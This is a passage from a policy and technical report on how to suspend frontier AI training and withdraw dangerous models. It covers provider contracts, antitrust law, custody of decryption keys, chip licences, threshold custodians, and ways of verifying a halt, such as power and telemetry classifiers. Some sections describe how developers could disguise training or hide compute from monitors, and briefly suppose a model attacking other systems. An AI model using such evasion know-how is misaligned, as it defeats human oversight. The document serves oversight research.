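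A cloud provider that wanted to add a suspension clause to a customer's contract might need its lenders' consent. Lenders that finance equipment for a particular contract commonly take rights over that contract and restrict changes to it. CoreWeave, for example, earns the vast majority of its revenue from multi-year take-or-pay contracts and borrows to buy the machines. It announced a $2.6 billion loan to buy and maintain equipment for its contract with OpenAI. A loan document on the financial site Boardroom Alpha defines that contract by name and date, which suggests that the lenders closely connect the loan to it.

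The provider's lenders would presumably care most about whether the customer keeps paying during a suspension. Those payments would let the provider repay its loans while the machines are idle, but a long suspension that excuses payment could push a heavily indebted provider into default. The developer could reassure the provider and its lenders by opening a standby letter of credit that pays the rent when the provider presents the certifier's notice.

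But a developer that pays for every idle hour has a strong reason to avoid being suspended, perhaps by hiding evidence. The provider could reduce the developer's bill by renting the machines to someone else. Suppose a one-month suspension covers machines that rent for $1.25 billion a month, and the provider re-lets half of them at 80% of the usual price. If it credits the full $500 million it earns to the developer, the developer's bill falls to $750 million. However, the re-let machines might not be available when the suspension ends.

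A supplier can also take on part of the risk. Nvidia has promised to pay for CoreWeave capacity that other customers don't take, under a $6.3 billion arrangement lasting until April 2032, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. It covers unsold capacity, so it probably wouldn't apply to machines a suspended developer was still paying for. An insurer or an industry fund could offer similar cover for wrongful suspensions, where making the developer pay is hardest to justify.

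### Antitrust law

In the United States, it could be illegal for several developers to agree to suspend training, or for several cloud companies to agree to refuse service to a developer that won't, even if everyone involved wants to prevent a disaster.

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But some kinds, such as price fixing and agreements between competitors to limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts don't weigh their effects. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output. If the court found that the agreement had no purpose besides limiting output, it would be unlikely to accept safety as a justification.

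The Supreme Court rejected such a justification in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that the society couldn't defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

A joint refusal to supply has similar problems. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal and would have been even if the copying was unlawful. Courts have since become more willing to examine the reasons for a boycott, but they remain suspicious when its members control something that a rival needs to compete. A few companies that own most of the world's large AI clusters would fit that description.

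Separate agreements between one developer and one provider carry less antitrust risk, because courts normally judge supplier-customer agreements under the rule of reason. But SpaceX and Google both rent compute to Anthropic and compete with it, so a plaintiff could describe a suspension agreement between either company and Anthropic as a deal between competitors to limit Anthropic's output. The risk would increase if each developer signed only if its rivals did too, since a court might then treat the separate contracts as a single agreement.

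Anthropic's experience with its pause pledge was a good reason to make long suspensions depend on what competitors do, but that kind of term is the most likely to raise antitrust concerns. It would be safer for a government to set the condition, or for each developer to respond independently to public information about its rivals.

Existing safe harbours help only in part. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. If the participants notify the authorities, it also limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The Act fits shared safety research much better than an agreement to stop training. The Justice Department can issue a letter stating in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but the letter wouldn't prevent a private lawsuit.

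Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers companies more protection against antitrust claims. It gives them a defence for actions they take under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and approved for national defence. The Attorney General has to find that an arrangement less harmful to competition would not achieve the same purpose. Officials used this section in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether the section could cover a joint pause in AI training, so a new law would be a more secure basis for one.

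### Would the promise be enforceable?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can allow a risky deal if the companies accept conditions that are effective, verifiable, and capable of being monitored and enforced. A writer whose team negotiated such agreements applied this test to the White House Accord in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. In the Accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls. A government lawyer would have replaced those words with "will" or "shall".

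The word "may" in the cloud companies' terms fails the test for the same reason, since it doesn't oblige a provider to act. The three-party agreement does much better, because a court or arbitrator could determine whether the provider stopped the named machines within four hours of a valid notice. The agreement would be effective only if it covered all the compute the developer could turn to, and verifiable only if someone could check that the work had stopped.

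The contract is hard to enforce against a provider that ignores the certifier's notice. Courts usually compensate the injured party for its loss, but the certifier loses nothing. The public bears the danger but is not a party to the contract. The parties could set a fixed payment for each day of delay, but American courts may refuse to enforce one that is out of proportion to the expected or actual loss. They could also agree that a court may order the provider to stop the machines, although a judge doesn't have to grant such an order and might take days to do so.

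The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can recommend that the president block a deal and can fine companies that break their promises. In 2024 it disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for breaching an agreement connected with the company's merger with Sprint. A private certifier has no comparable power, which is the best argument for putting the duty to suspend into law.

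### Statutory duties

California came close to regulating compute providers directly in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer that used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. They would also have needed to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the resources that such a customer was using to train or run its models.

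Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but omits the shutdown duty for cluster operators.

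Even SB 1047 would only have required operators to be able to shut down a customer, without specifying when they had to do it. The fines were also small for this industry, at up to $50,000 for an operator's first violation and $10 million in total for related ones. The bill would still have been useful to a suspension agreement, because every large provider in California would have had to build a working way to shut down customers before anyone asked for a suspension.

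The European Union can restrict a model directly. Under its AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model is its developer, not the cloud company. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the European Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could use these powers from August 2026.

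These powers concern a model's place on the European market, so they are poorly suited to stopping a training run in Texas. But the Act also lets a developer offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding. A developer could offer a pre-agreed suspension as one of these commitments. Once it was binding, the Commission could enforce it against the developer, but the cloud company would still need its own contract to cut the developer off.

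Current US proposals, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, also focus on developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the government apply export controls to foreign customers who use advanced American chips through the cloud. A provider might then have to refuse a developer in another country. The bill would not affect an American developer training in an American data centre.

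## Custody of keys, licences and model weights

A contract can require a compute provider to stop a developer's machines, but the machines keep running until someone at the provider acts. A custodian who holds something the work needs, such as a key, can stop at least part of the work by withholding it, even if the provider is slow or unwilling. How much stops depends on what the custodian holds and how often the work needs it.

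### What a custodian can hold

| Held by the custodian | Withholding it stops | What keeps running | Do copies defeat it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account credentials | New logins, new jobs and changes to the rented machines | Jobs that have already started, unless the provider ends them | Yes, if the developer has a spare credential or another account |
| Key to encrypted weights | Loading the model onto a machine, or resuming from an encrypted checkpoint | Machines that have already decrypted the weights | Yes, if anyone kept the key or an unencrypted copy |
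| Authority to renew chip licences | All licensed work on a chip, once its licence expires | Work until the expiry, and any chip that doesn't check for a licence | Copied weights don't help on licensed chips, but they still work on others |

Credentials are the easiest to hand over, because cloud accounts already use them. The custodian would keep the administrator's credentials and give the developer's engineers temporary ones lasting, say, 12 hours. However, a customer can normally ask the provider to reset a lost password, so the provider would have to promise not to do this without the custodian's consent.

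Custody of weights usually involves two keys. One encrypts the weights, and the second, which never leaves the custodian's hardware, encrypts the first. When a server starts, the custodian decrypts the first key at its request, and the server uses that key to decrypt the weights into its accelerators' memory. The server can then run the model without the custodian, so a custodian that later refuses to decrypt the key can prevent a restart but can't stop a model that is already running.

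The parties could close this gap by requiring each server to request permission again every few hours and erase the weights if the custodian refuses. The custodian would then need evidence that each server runs the software that does this. Confidential computing, which many recent processors and accelerators support, can supply some of that evidence. It isolates a job from the machine's owner and produces a signed report of the software the job started with.

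Copies of the weights are harder to control. Training produces the weights, so the developer has them unencrypted from the beginning. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is two terabytes and would fit on a portable drive. If one unencrypted copy exists outside the arrangement, encryption may still hinder thieves, but withholding the key no longer prevents the developer from running the model. Custody therefore has to start with the first checkpoint.

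A custodian could also hold a copy of the weights. This would restrain the developer only if the custodian had the only copy, but then a fire or a software fault could destroy months of work. Keeping several encrypted copies and a well-protected key is much safer.

### Stopping a training run

An orderly stop in a cloud has five steps.

1. **Block new jobs.** The provider closes the queue for the clusters in the agreement and turns off automatic restarts. This comes first because large clusters often restart a failed job from its latest checkpoint, and the software might treat the suspension as one more hardware fault.
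2. **Save the training state.** A full checkpoint contains the weights, the running averages that the training method uses to adjust them, and the run's position in the data. For illustration, a trillion weights at 14 bytes each make a checkpoint of 14 terabytes, which takes 140 seconds to write at 100 gigabytes a second. Someone should check that the file is readable before the run ends.
3. **End the run.** The provider stops the job on every machine and confirms that the accelerators are idle. It leaves storage and networking on, since cutting them off caused much of the damage in Railway's outage.
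4. **Withdraw credentials.** The provider cancels the credentials for the covered work and adds a rule refusing requests from temporary ones, which can otherwise stay valid for hours. The custodian stops releasing the key to the checkpoint. Credentials for safety work and for reading logs remain valid.
5. **Preserve the logs.** The provider copies its records of jobs, commands and data transfers to storage that nobody can alter for a fixed period. It should turn on protection against deletion at the start, even though the last records arrive at the end.

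A provider that rents out bare machines may not control the software that saves checkpoints. The developer should therefore install a stop command in advance and let the provider test it. If the command fails, the provider can still disconnect the machines. A run that saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes would lose at most half an hour of work, so it should not continue just because a save fails.

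To lift the suspension, the custodian releases the key and the provider restores credentials. The provider then loads the checkpoint on a few machines before reopening the whole cluster. The parties should rehearse this too.

### Withdrawing a model from several clouds

Once a dangerous model exists, restricting training becomes less relevant and the authorities have to concentrate on inference, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out. The model may be running in several places. Anthropic, for example, relies on both Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to Techzine's *Cerebras partnership breathes new life into AWS Trainium*.

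The certifier would first send every provider the same notice with the same start time. The notice should identify the model by a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, because each cloud may sell it under a different name. Converting the weights to suit a provider's chips changes their fingerprint, so the developer would have to register each version beforehand.

At the start time, all the clouds stop accepting new requests for the model. If one cloud stops early, load-balancing software may send its users to the others. The developer can redirect requests to an older model that the suspension doesn't cover, which matters to a hospital or bank that has built the service into its work.

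Requests already in progress need a deadline. A chatbot finishes its answer in seconds or minutes, but an agent may be halfway through a task that takes hours, such as moving a company's files. The agreement might allow agents ten minutes to save their work before all sessions end. If the model itself is attacking other systems, the certifier should be able to set that allowance to zero.

Each provider then shuts down its copies of the model and turns off the software that would start new ones when demand rises. It clears requests queued for overnight processing and withdraws credentials, while the custodian withholds the decryption key. Providers must keep the logs and protect users' private data. Finally, each provider reports how many copies are still running, and the suspension is complete only when every provider reports zero.

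If each provider independently has a 95% chance of finishing the suspension on time, the chance that all of them do is about 86% with three providers (0.95³) and 77% with five. Withholding a shared decryption key would help with latecomers, because their servers couldn't reload the model after a restart.

### Licences that a chip checks for itself

A chip licence restrains whoever has the chip, including a developer that owns its data centre and has no compute provider. The usual proposal is offline licensing, in which the chip stops or slows down unless it receives a signed permission that soon runs out. Under the design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a renewal would go like this:

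1. The chip generates a random number that it will use only once.
2. The operator sends the number to the custodian by any available route. The chip itself needs no internet connection, which is why the licensing is "offline".
3. If the work may continue, the custodian signs the number with a private key.
4. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. The manufacturer has built this public key permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the chip keeps working until the permission runs out.

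The random number prevents an operator from reusing an old licence. It is 128 bits long, so the chance that it matches one the custodian has signed before is negligible. The paper's calculation assumes two licences a day, which suggests that the custodian's refusal to sign would take effect within about 12 hours.

The design spreads the check across many small blocks, each controlling part of the chip. Ansari reports that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Each block has an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, so a licence can expire after a set amount of computation rather than at a set time.

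A chip that stops completely when its licence expires would lose any work since the last checkpoint. It could instead slow to a speed that is useless for training but sufficient to save a new checkpoint.

The private key is the main weakness. Anyone who stole it could license every chip that accepts it, and the custodian couldn't change the public key in chips already sold. If the custodian lost the private key, those chips would never work again. The manufacturer can reduce both dangers by building several public keys into each chip, and several custodians can divide control of the private key.

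### Hardware guarantees and the Compute Pause Button

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) put the check in a separate "guarantee processor". This processor shares a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip and monitors all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip. Because it is programmable, the parties could use it to enforce, for example, a cap on training operations and later a complete stop.

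Ansari considers one enclosure easier to protect than thousands of blocks spread across a chip, but a single enclosure is also a single point of failure. All the chip's traffic would pass through the guarantee processor, and nobody has published how much this would slow the chip.

Adapting the performance counters in existing chips would be the cheapest option. The H100 already tracks operations, memory use and traffic between chips. But engineers designed these counters to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware (its built-in software) can access them. Ansari therefore suggests using the counters in the near term, where providers cooperate, and using enclosed processors for treaties between rivals.

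The Compute Pause Button is a planned global system, built partly from such hardware, for temporarily halting the training of models above a compute threshold. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. The plan combines technical controls on chips, records of where chips are and who uses them, and legal limits on production and export. They argue that the system would probably collapse if any one of the three were missing.

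The technical controls include offline licences, tamper-proof caps on the number of operations, limits on how many chips can work together, and locks that restrict which models may run. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a compute threshold to a capability test as the trigger, because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought to look for. Expert panels would revise the threshold as training became more efficient.

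Governments already control chip exports, and cloud companies already keep usage records. But Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some mechanisms are not ready to deploy, particularly those that require hardware changes. Ansari cites one review that found no working prototypes of on-chip controls, and an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them. Widespread deployment would take about four more years.

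| Measure | What exists | What someone must build | Estimated lead time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orderly stop in a cloud | Tools for ending jobs and withdrawing credentials | Contracts, stop commands and rehearsals | Weeks to months (a rough judgement) |
| Custody of decryption keys | Encryption, secure key storage and confidential computing | A system covering every checkpoint and server | Months (a rough judgement) |
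| Checks on exported chips' locations, users and uses | Some tools and legal powers | Reliable procedures | About one year |
| Licence blocks or FlexHEG | Published designs | Working chips, factories' support and a large installed stock | About 5.5 to 8 years in total |

The one-year figure comes from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The paper's methods would help a government find out where chips are and who uses them, but wouldn't stop a chip from working.

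If chip firms started at the end of 2026 and completed the two stages one after the other, widespread use would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. An agreement signed now has to rely on credentials, decryption keys and the cloud companies' own controls. It could require the developer to buy chips with licence checks once they are available, so that its stock of chips gradually becomes easier to suspend.

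### Sharing control among five custodians

One custodian could be bribed, make a mistake or go offline. Threshold approval reduces these risks by requiring the consent of at least k out of n custodians. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to do this with a secret key in 1979. To require three people, someone hides the secret s in a formula such as

f(x) = s + ax + bx²,

where a and b are random, and gives each custodian the value of f at a different x. (Real systems use remainder arithmetic so that the values reveal nothing by themselves.) Any three values determine the curve and therefore s, but two leave every possible secret equally likely.

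Shamir's method briefly reassembles the secret in one place, where someone could copy it. Threshold signatures avoid this, because each custodian contributes part of a signature and no machine ever holds the complete private key. They suit chip licences better, since a copied key would let someone renew licences indefinitely.

Suppose, for illustration, that five custodians control the renewal of a default-off licence. During a valid suspension each wrongly approves renewal with probability 10%, and at other times each is wrongly unavailable with probability 5%. Assume that the custodians act independently. If three must approve, the suspension fails when at least three make the wrong decision, which has a probability of

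10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.86%. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four custodians out of five. A wrongful outage also needs at least three failures, since two missing custodians still leave enough to approve, so its probability is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00116,

or about 0.12%.

| Approvals needed | Suspension fails | Wrongful outage |
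| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

Requiring approval from three of five custodians makes both failed suspensions and outages less likely than relying on a single custodian. Requiring a fourth approval makes a failed suspension nearly 19 times less likely than requiring three, but outages about 20 times more likely.

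These chances are for one renewal. If licences are renewed daily and errors are independent from day to day, a two-week suspension has about an 11% chance of failing at least once when three custodians must approve, and 0.6% when four must. But a custodian that misreads the notice on Monday will probably misread it on Tuesday too, so the chance with three approvals is between 0.86% and 11%.

Daily renewal would cause more outages, about eight a year if four approvals were required. If each licence lasted two days and the custodians still renewed it daily, an outage would occur only after two failed attempts in a row, which would happen about once in five years if the failures were independent. However, a suspension could then take up to two days to take effect.

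The most important assumption is that the custodians act independently. Suppose one company owns three of the five, and those three always act together. If three approvals are enough, the company alone decides the outcome, so the risk of a failed suspension returns to 10% and the risk of an outage to 5%, as with a single custodian. Requiring four approvals reduces the risk of a failed suspension to 1.9%, because the company then needs one of the other two custodians to approve, but the risk of an outage is 5.2%.

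A shared jurisdiction has a similar effect even if the owners are different. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a government orders all five custodians to renew and they obey (see "When a government compels or forbids a cut-off"). This risk and the custodians' own errors together make the suspension fail 2.8% of the time if three approvals are required and 2.0% if four are. Requiring the fourth approval now helps very little. Custodians can also fail together if they use the same signing software or the same cloud.

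The internet's address system has used threshold approval since 2010. ICANN, which coordinates it, keeps the system's main signing key in secure hardware at two sites, and using the key normally requires at least three of a site's seven volunteer key holders to attend. The volunteers come from many countries, but both sites are in the United States, so the key holders are more independent of one another than the equipment is. When the pandemic restricted travel in April 2020, ICANN signed nine months of records in advance instead of the usual three. That was sensible for a system that must never stop, but custodians who issued nine months of compute licences in advance could not enforce a suspension until those licences ran out.

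### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" that would stop frontier training for about ten years, Nautilus reported. Factories would switch from making chips that can train new frontier models to making inference-only chips, which would run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training needs. Some of these chips might run only models that had passed safety standards.

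*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday (also published in English by Mint), describes a plan to phase out older training-capable chips as new ones become available. Until then, inspectors would have to make sure that the old chips weren't used for training. The plan relies on a few suppliers that are hard to replace, such as the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

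The hardwired pause does not depend on a custodian renewing it, and nobody can cancel it with a signature, so it is durable but hard to reverse. Late in the pause, governments that wanted to resume training would have to wait for factories to make suitable chips again. A suspension of a few days would therefore be a much better response to an alarm that might be false.

The best argument for custody comes from a model of an AI pause between two rival countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months while both countries have stopped improving their models. A country that secretly restarts can therefore advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. In the paper's example, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader if it restarts at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if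 it restarts after two years.

Gan estimates that the countries would stop finding cooperation worthwhile after 18.9 months, because the monitoring needed to deter cheating would by then cost more than they gained. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, still far short of ten years. The numbers come from an invented scenario, but the mechanism is plausible. The hardwired pause, which Gan doesn't examine, would weaken the mechanism by ending the growth in training-capable compute.

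More efficient training methods could undermine the pause in another way. William Fithian, a statistician and co-author of the proposal, told Nautilus that GPT-6 Astra's run on more than 100,000 chips probably took four to six months. As an illustration, if the number of chips needed for such a run halved every year, about 3,100 would be enough after five years and about 100 after ten. Inspectors could easily notice 100,000 missing chips, but 100 would be very hard to find.

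A reliable count of existing chips is therefore essential, as Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge. Fithian thinks such a count is feasible because companies leave extensive records when they buy, sell or write off such expensive equipment. This method should work well for law-abiding firms but much less well for a government hiding its own chips.

The proposal also needs a clearer line between training and inference chips than exists today. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's latest TPU as suitable for both. Roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips train and serve Anthropic's models in a single cluster. Some other chips target inference, but being good at inference doesn't make a chip unusable for training. An inference-only chip would have to be so bad at training that even a very large number of them would be of little use for it.

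A chip with one model's weights built into its circuits comes closest. The start-up Taalas has made one, the HC1, for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Taalas claims that it produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, though AI Central's *Hardwired* notes that no independent tests have appeared. Frontier models are far larger, and the HC1 does not show that the approach would work for them.

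Such a chip would also make mistakes hard to correct. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea* points out that nobody can change or replace the built-in model without making a new chip. AI Central reports that the HC1 has some memory for adapters, small sets of extra numbers that adjust a model's behaviour. An adapter might fix a fault, but it might also undo the behaviour inspectors had approved.

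Even a perfect inference-only chip wouldn't stop all progress. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that strong models can produce better training data and so help capabilities keep improving. Developers would struggle to train on that data during a hardwired pause, but they could store it for later. They could also let existing models reason for longer or give them better tools. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* goes further, arguing that the era of rapid growth in training runs is ending. But the scale of the Astra run suggests that training still matters a great deal, so blocking it would probably slow progress considerably.

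The most immediate objection is political. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can check on the other. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September because he wanted America to stay ahead of China. Amodei opposes any pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Wesley Holliday, another co-author of the proposal, told Nautilus that political willingness was possibly the hardest part, but that serious AI-enabled cyberattacks could quickly change what policymakers consider reasonable.

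Other proposals start with existing chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as a stopgap, requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying mainly on checks that allow only inference, because checks on training itself would let some training continue, though they would probably be harder to build. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the companies instead of waiting years for new verification technology. Inspectors could start long before chip factories could change their products, and they could monitor the old training-capable chips until the new ones arrived.

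## Verifying that the suspended work has stopped

After ordering a suspension, the certifier has to find out whether the work has actually stopped. That involves three separate claims:

1. The named account is closed, so the developer can't log in or start jobs through it.
2. The declared machines are not doing prohibited work. They may be idle, or running something the agreement allows.
3. No undeclared machines are doing the prohibited work.

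‌Closing an account or monitoring declared machines does not alone show that the suspended work has stopped. A provider could truthfully report that it had closed an account while the developer kept training through a second one. Inspectors could watch every declared machine and miss a cluster the developer never listed.

The provider's access logs are good evidence that an account is closed, and the certifier can check this by trying to start a small test job. The certifier also needs measurements of what the declared machines are doing. It needs records of who owns and rents accelerators elsewhere to check for undeclared machines, and no single provider has those records.

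A report from the provider alone is weak evidence if the provider depends on the developer's business or is the same company. The developer's logs add little, because the developer also wants the work to continue. The certifier learns more from someone with a different interest, such as the electricity company, which can supply meter readings, or an inspector whom neither the provider nor the developer pays. A provider that competes with the developer might instead exaggerate a breach to prolong the suspension.

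### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Billing records | How many accelerators a customer rented, and for how long | What the accelerators did, and any use the provider didn't bill |
| Utilisation data | How busy each accelerator was, and roughly what kind of work it did | Whether someone altered the readings |
| Power use | Whether machines are idle, and sometimes whether they are training | Whose work it is, and on which model |
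| Network traffic | Whether machines exchange as much data as a large training run needs, and whether large files leave the site | What encrypted traffic contains |
| Chip attestation | Which software a machine started with | What any other machine is running |
| Site inspection | How many accelerators a site holds, how they are connected, and how staff explain their use | What a chip is computing |

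Verifying that machines are idle is much easier than verifying that they are doing only permitted work. An H100 accelerator draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw about 70 megawatts at full load, before cooling. If they all stop, the site's electricity meter will show the drop. If 1,000 of them keep working, they add only 0.7 megawatts, which the site's normal variation could hide, so the certifier would need meters on individual racks.

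Evidence about undeclared machines has to come from outside the declared sites. Sales records, providers' customer lists, the power supplied to large buildings and information from staff can all help locate accelerators. AI Frontiers argues that inspectors who could question employees, examine hardware and read company records would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. This is plausible for a run on 100,000 accelerators, which needs many engineers and a great deal of electricity, but much less plausible for a run on 1,000.

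These measures can reduce the number of unaccounted-for accelerators until there are too few to matter for the suspended work, but they cannot prove that no undeclared machines exist.

### How providers count compute and recognise training

A provider can estimate the size of a job with a simple formula:

operations = accelerators × seconds × operations per second for each accelerator.

The provider's billing records show how many accelerators a customer rented and for how long. The provider has to estimate how fast they ran, because that depends on the customer's software, but the chip's maximum speed limits the total number of operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a customer that rented 1,000 H100s for two weeks can't have performed more than about 1.2×10^24 of these operations. The limit would be twice as high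 for 8-bit arithmetic.

A provider can classify work by its pattern of hardware use. A large pretraining run keeps thousands of accelerators steadily busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data. Inference load rises and falls with user demand. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the model spends much of the run attempting tasks, which looks like inference.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests how well software can recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The paper uses readings taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the work that wasn't training. It did not need access to the customer's code, data or model.

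Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training in 20 broad ways, testing the classifier each time on a kind of disguise it hadn't seen. It still caught at least 90% of the training for 15 of the 20, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest. They point out that a regulator would probably accept more false alarms to miss fewer runs, while a provider would prefer the reverse, to avoid flagging legitimate customers. A suspension agreement should therefore set the classifier's sensitivity in advance instead of leaving it to the provider.

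The readings are useful only if nobody can change them. A cloud customer normally can't alter the provider's measurements, but a company that owns its machines controls all the software on them. Rahman and Tajdari say that such a company's chips would need hardware that prevents tampering.

A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single H200 accelerator. He used recordings of the permitted work, inference and idling, to build a monitor that flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including disguised training, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It also detected all 188 short bursts of training that Kimpson hid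 within inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

These results are impressive, but they come from one accelerator running a very small model. If 100,000 accelerators also gave one false alarm each every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. Because a large training run uses thousands of machines together, inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands at once. Nobody has yet tested that at this scale.

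The monitor also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves something out, the monitor may raise constant alarms, which reveal the mistake. But some faulty recordings cause it to miss training. Inspectors can run a known training job to see if the monitor flags it, though Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every fault. Inspectors should therefore supervise the recording, ideally before a trigger gives the developer a reason to interfere.

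Inspectors may be able to attach a meter only where electricity enters the building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether such a meter could detect training. In most large training runs, the accelerators calculate together, then use less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with it. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the cases without a large run. Against the most effective disguise they tried, it still detected at least 87% of runs over a full day. In small experiments, training equally well with that disguise took 93% to 267% more compute.

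The study used only simulated power data, so the method still needs a test at a real data centre. It detects the power rhythm of training, so other work with a similar rhythm can set it off. A certifier could reasonably inspect the site after an alarm, but the alarm would be weak grounds for declaring a breach.

### The AI Futures Project's compute disclosures

Power readings can show that an accelerator is training, but not whether it is training a more capable model or a filter that blocks harmful requests. An agreement that lets safety work continue needs a way to distinguish the two. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed one, called verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD). A company would publish regular accounts of how it uses its compute, and an independent auditor would check them.

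*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) starts with a log of everything the company runs. Each entry gives the accelerator-hours used, the type of chip, the time, and the person or access key responsible. Research entries also list the code, the datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents the work started. Inference entries also record the model, the number of tokens, and whether the results will feed into training. They include the conversation unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep it.

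The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. AI systems and human reviewers sort the work into categories. Any work that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. The company separately estimates how much of its compute was idle.

Dean and Larsen give two invented disclosures, one for a company developing AI at full speed and one for a company that has slowed down.

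| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

During a suspension of all capabilities research, the top row would have to fall to zero.

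The company might publish such a disclosure every two weeks. It would explain its methods, list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, estimate the error rate, and describe perhaps 30 projects classified as outside capabilities research. These projects would be chosen at random, with those that used more compute more likely to be picked. If, for example, 5% of the compute in this group actually went to capabilities research, 30 independent draws would include at least one such project about 79% of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰), though a reader would still have to recognise it from its description.

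Two weeks is too long to wait during a suspension of a few days, so the certifier would need direct access to the log. An auditor who already knew the company's systems could check it much faster than one who had just arrived.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) divides the auditor's work into checking that the compute the auditor can see matches the company's account and checking that the company has no hidden compute. He argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs both checks, unless it simply switches off the accelerators. Even a rule that only requires safeguards could fail if the company left them off on machines the auditor couldn't see.

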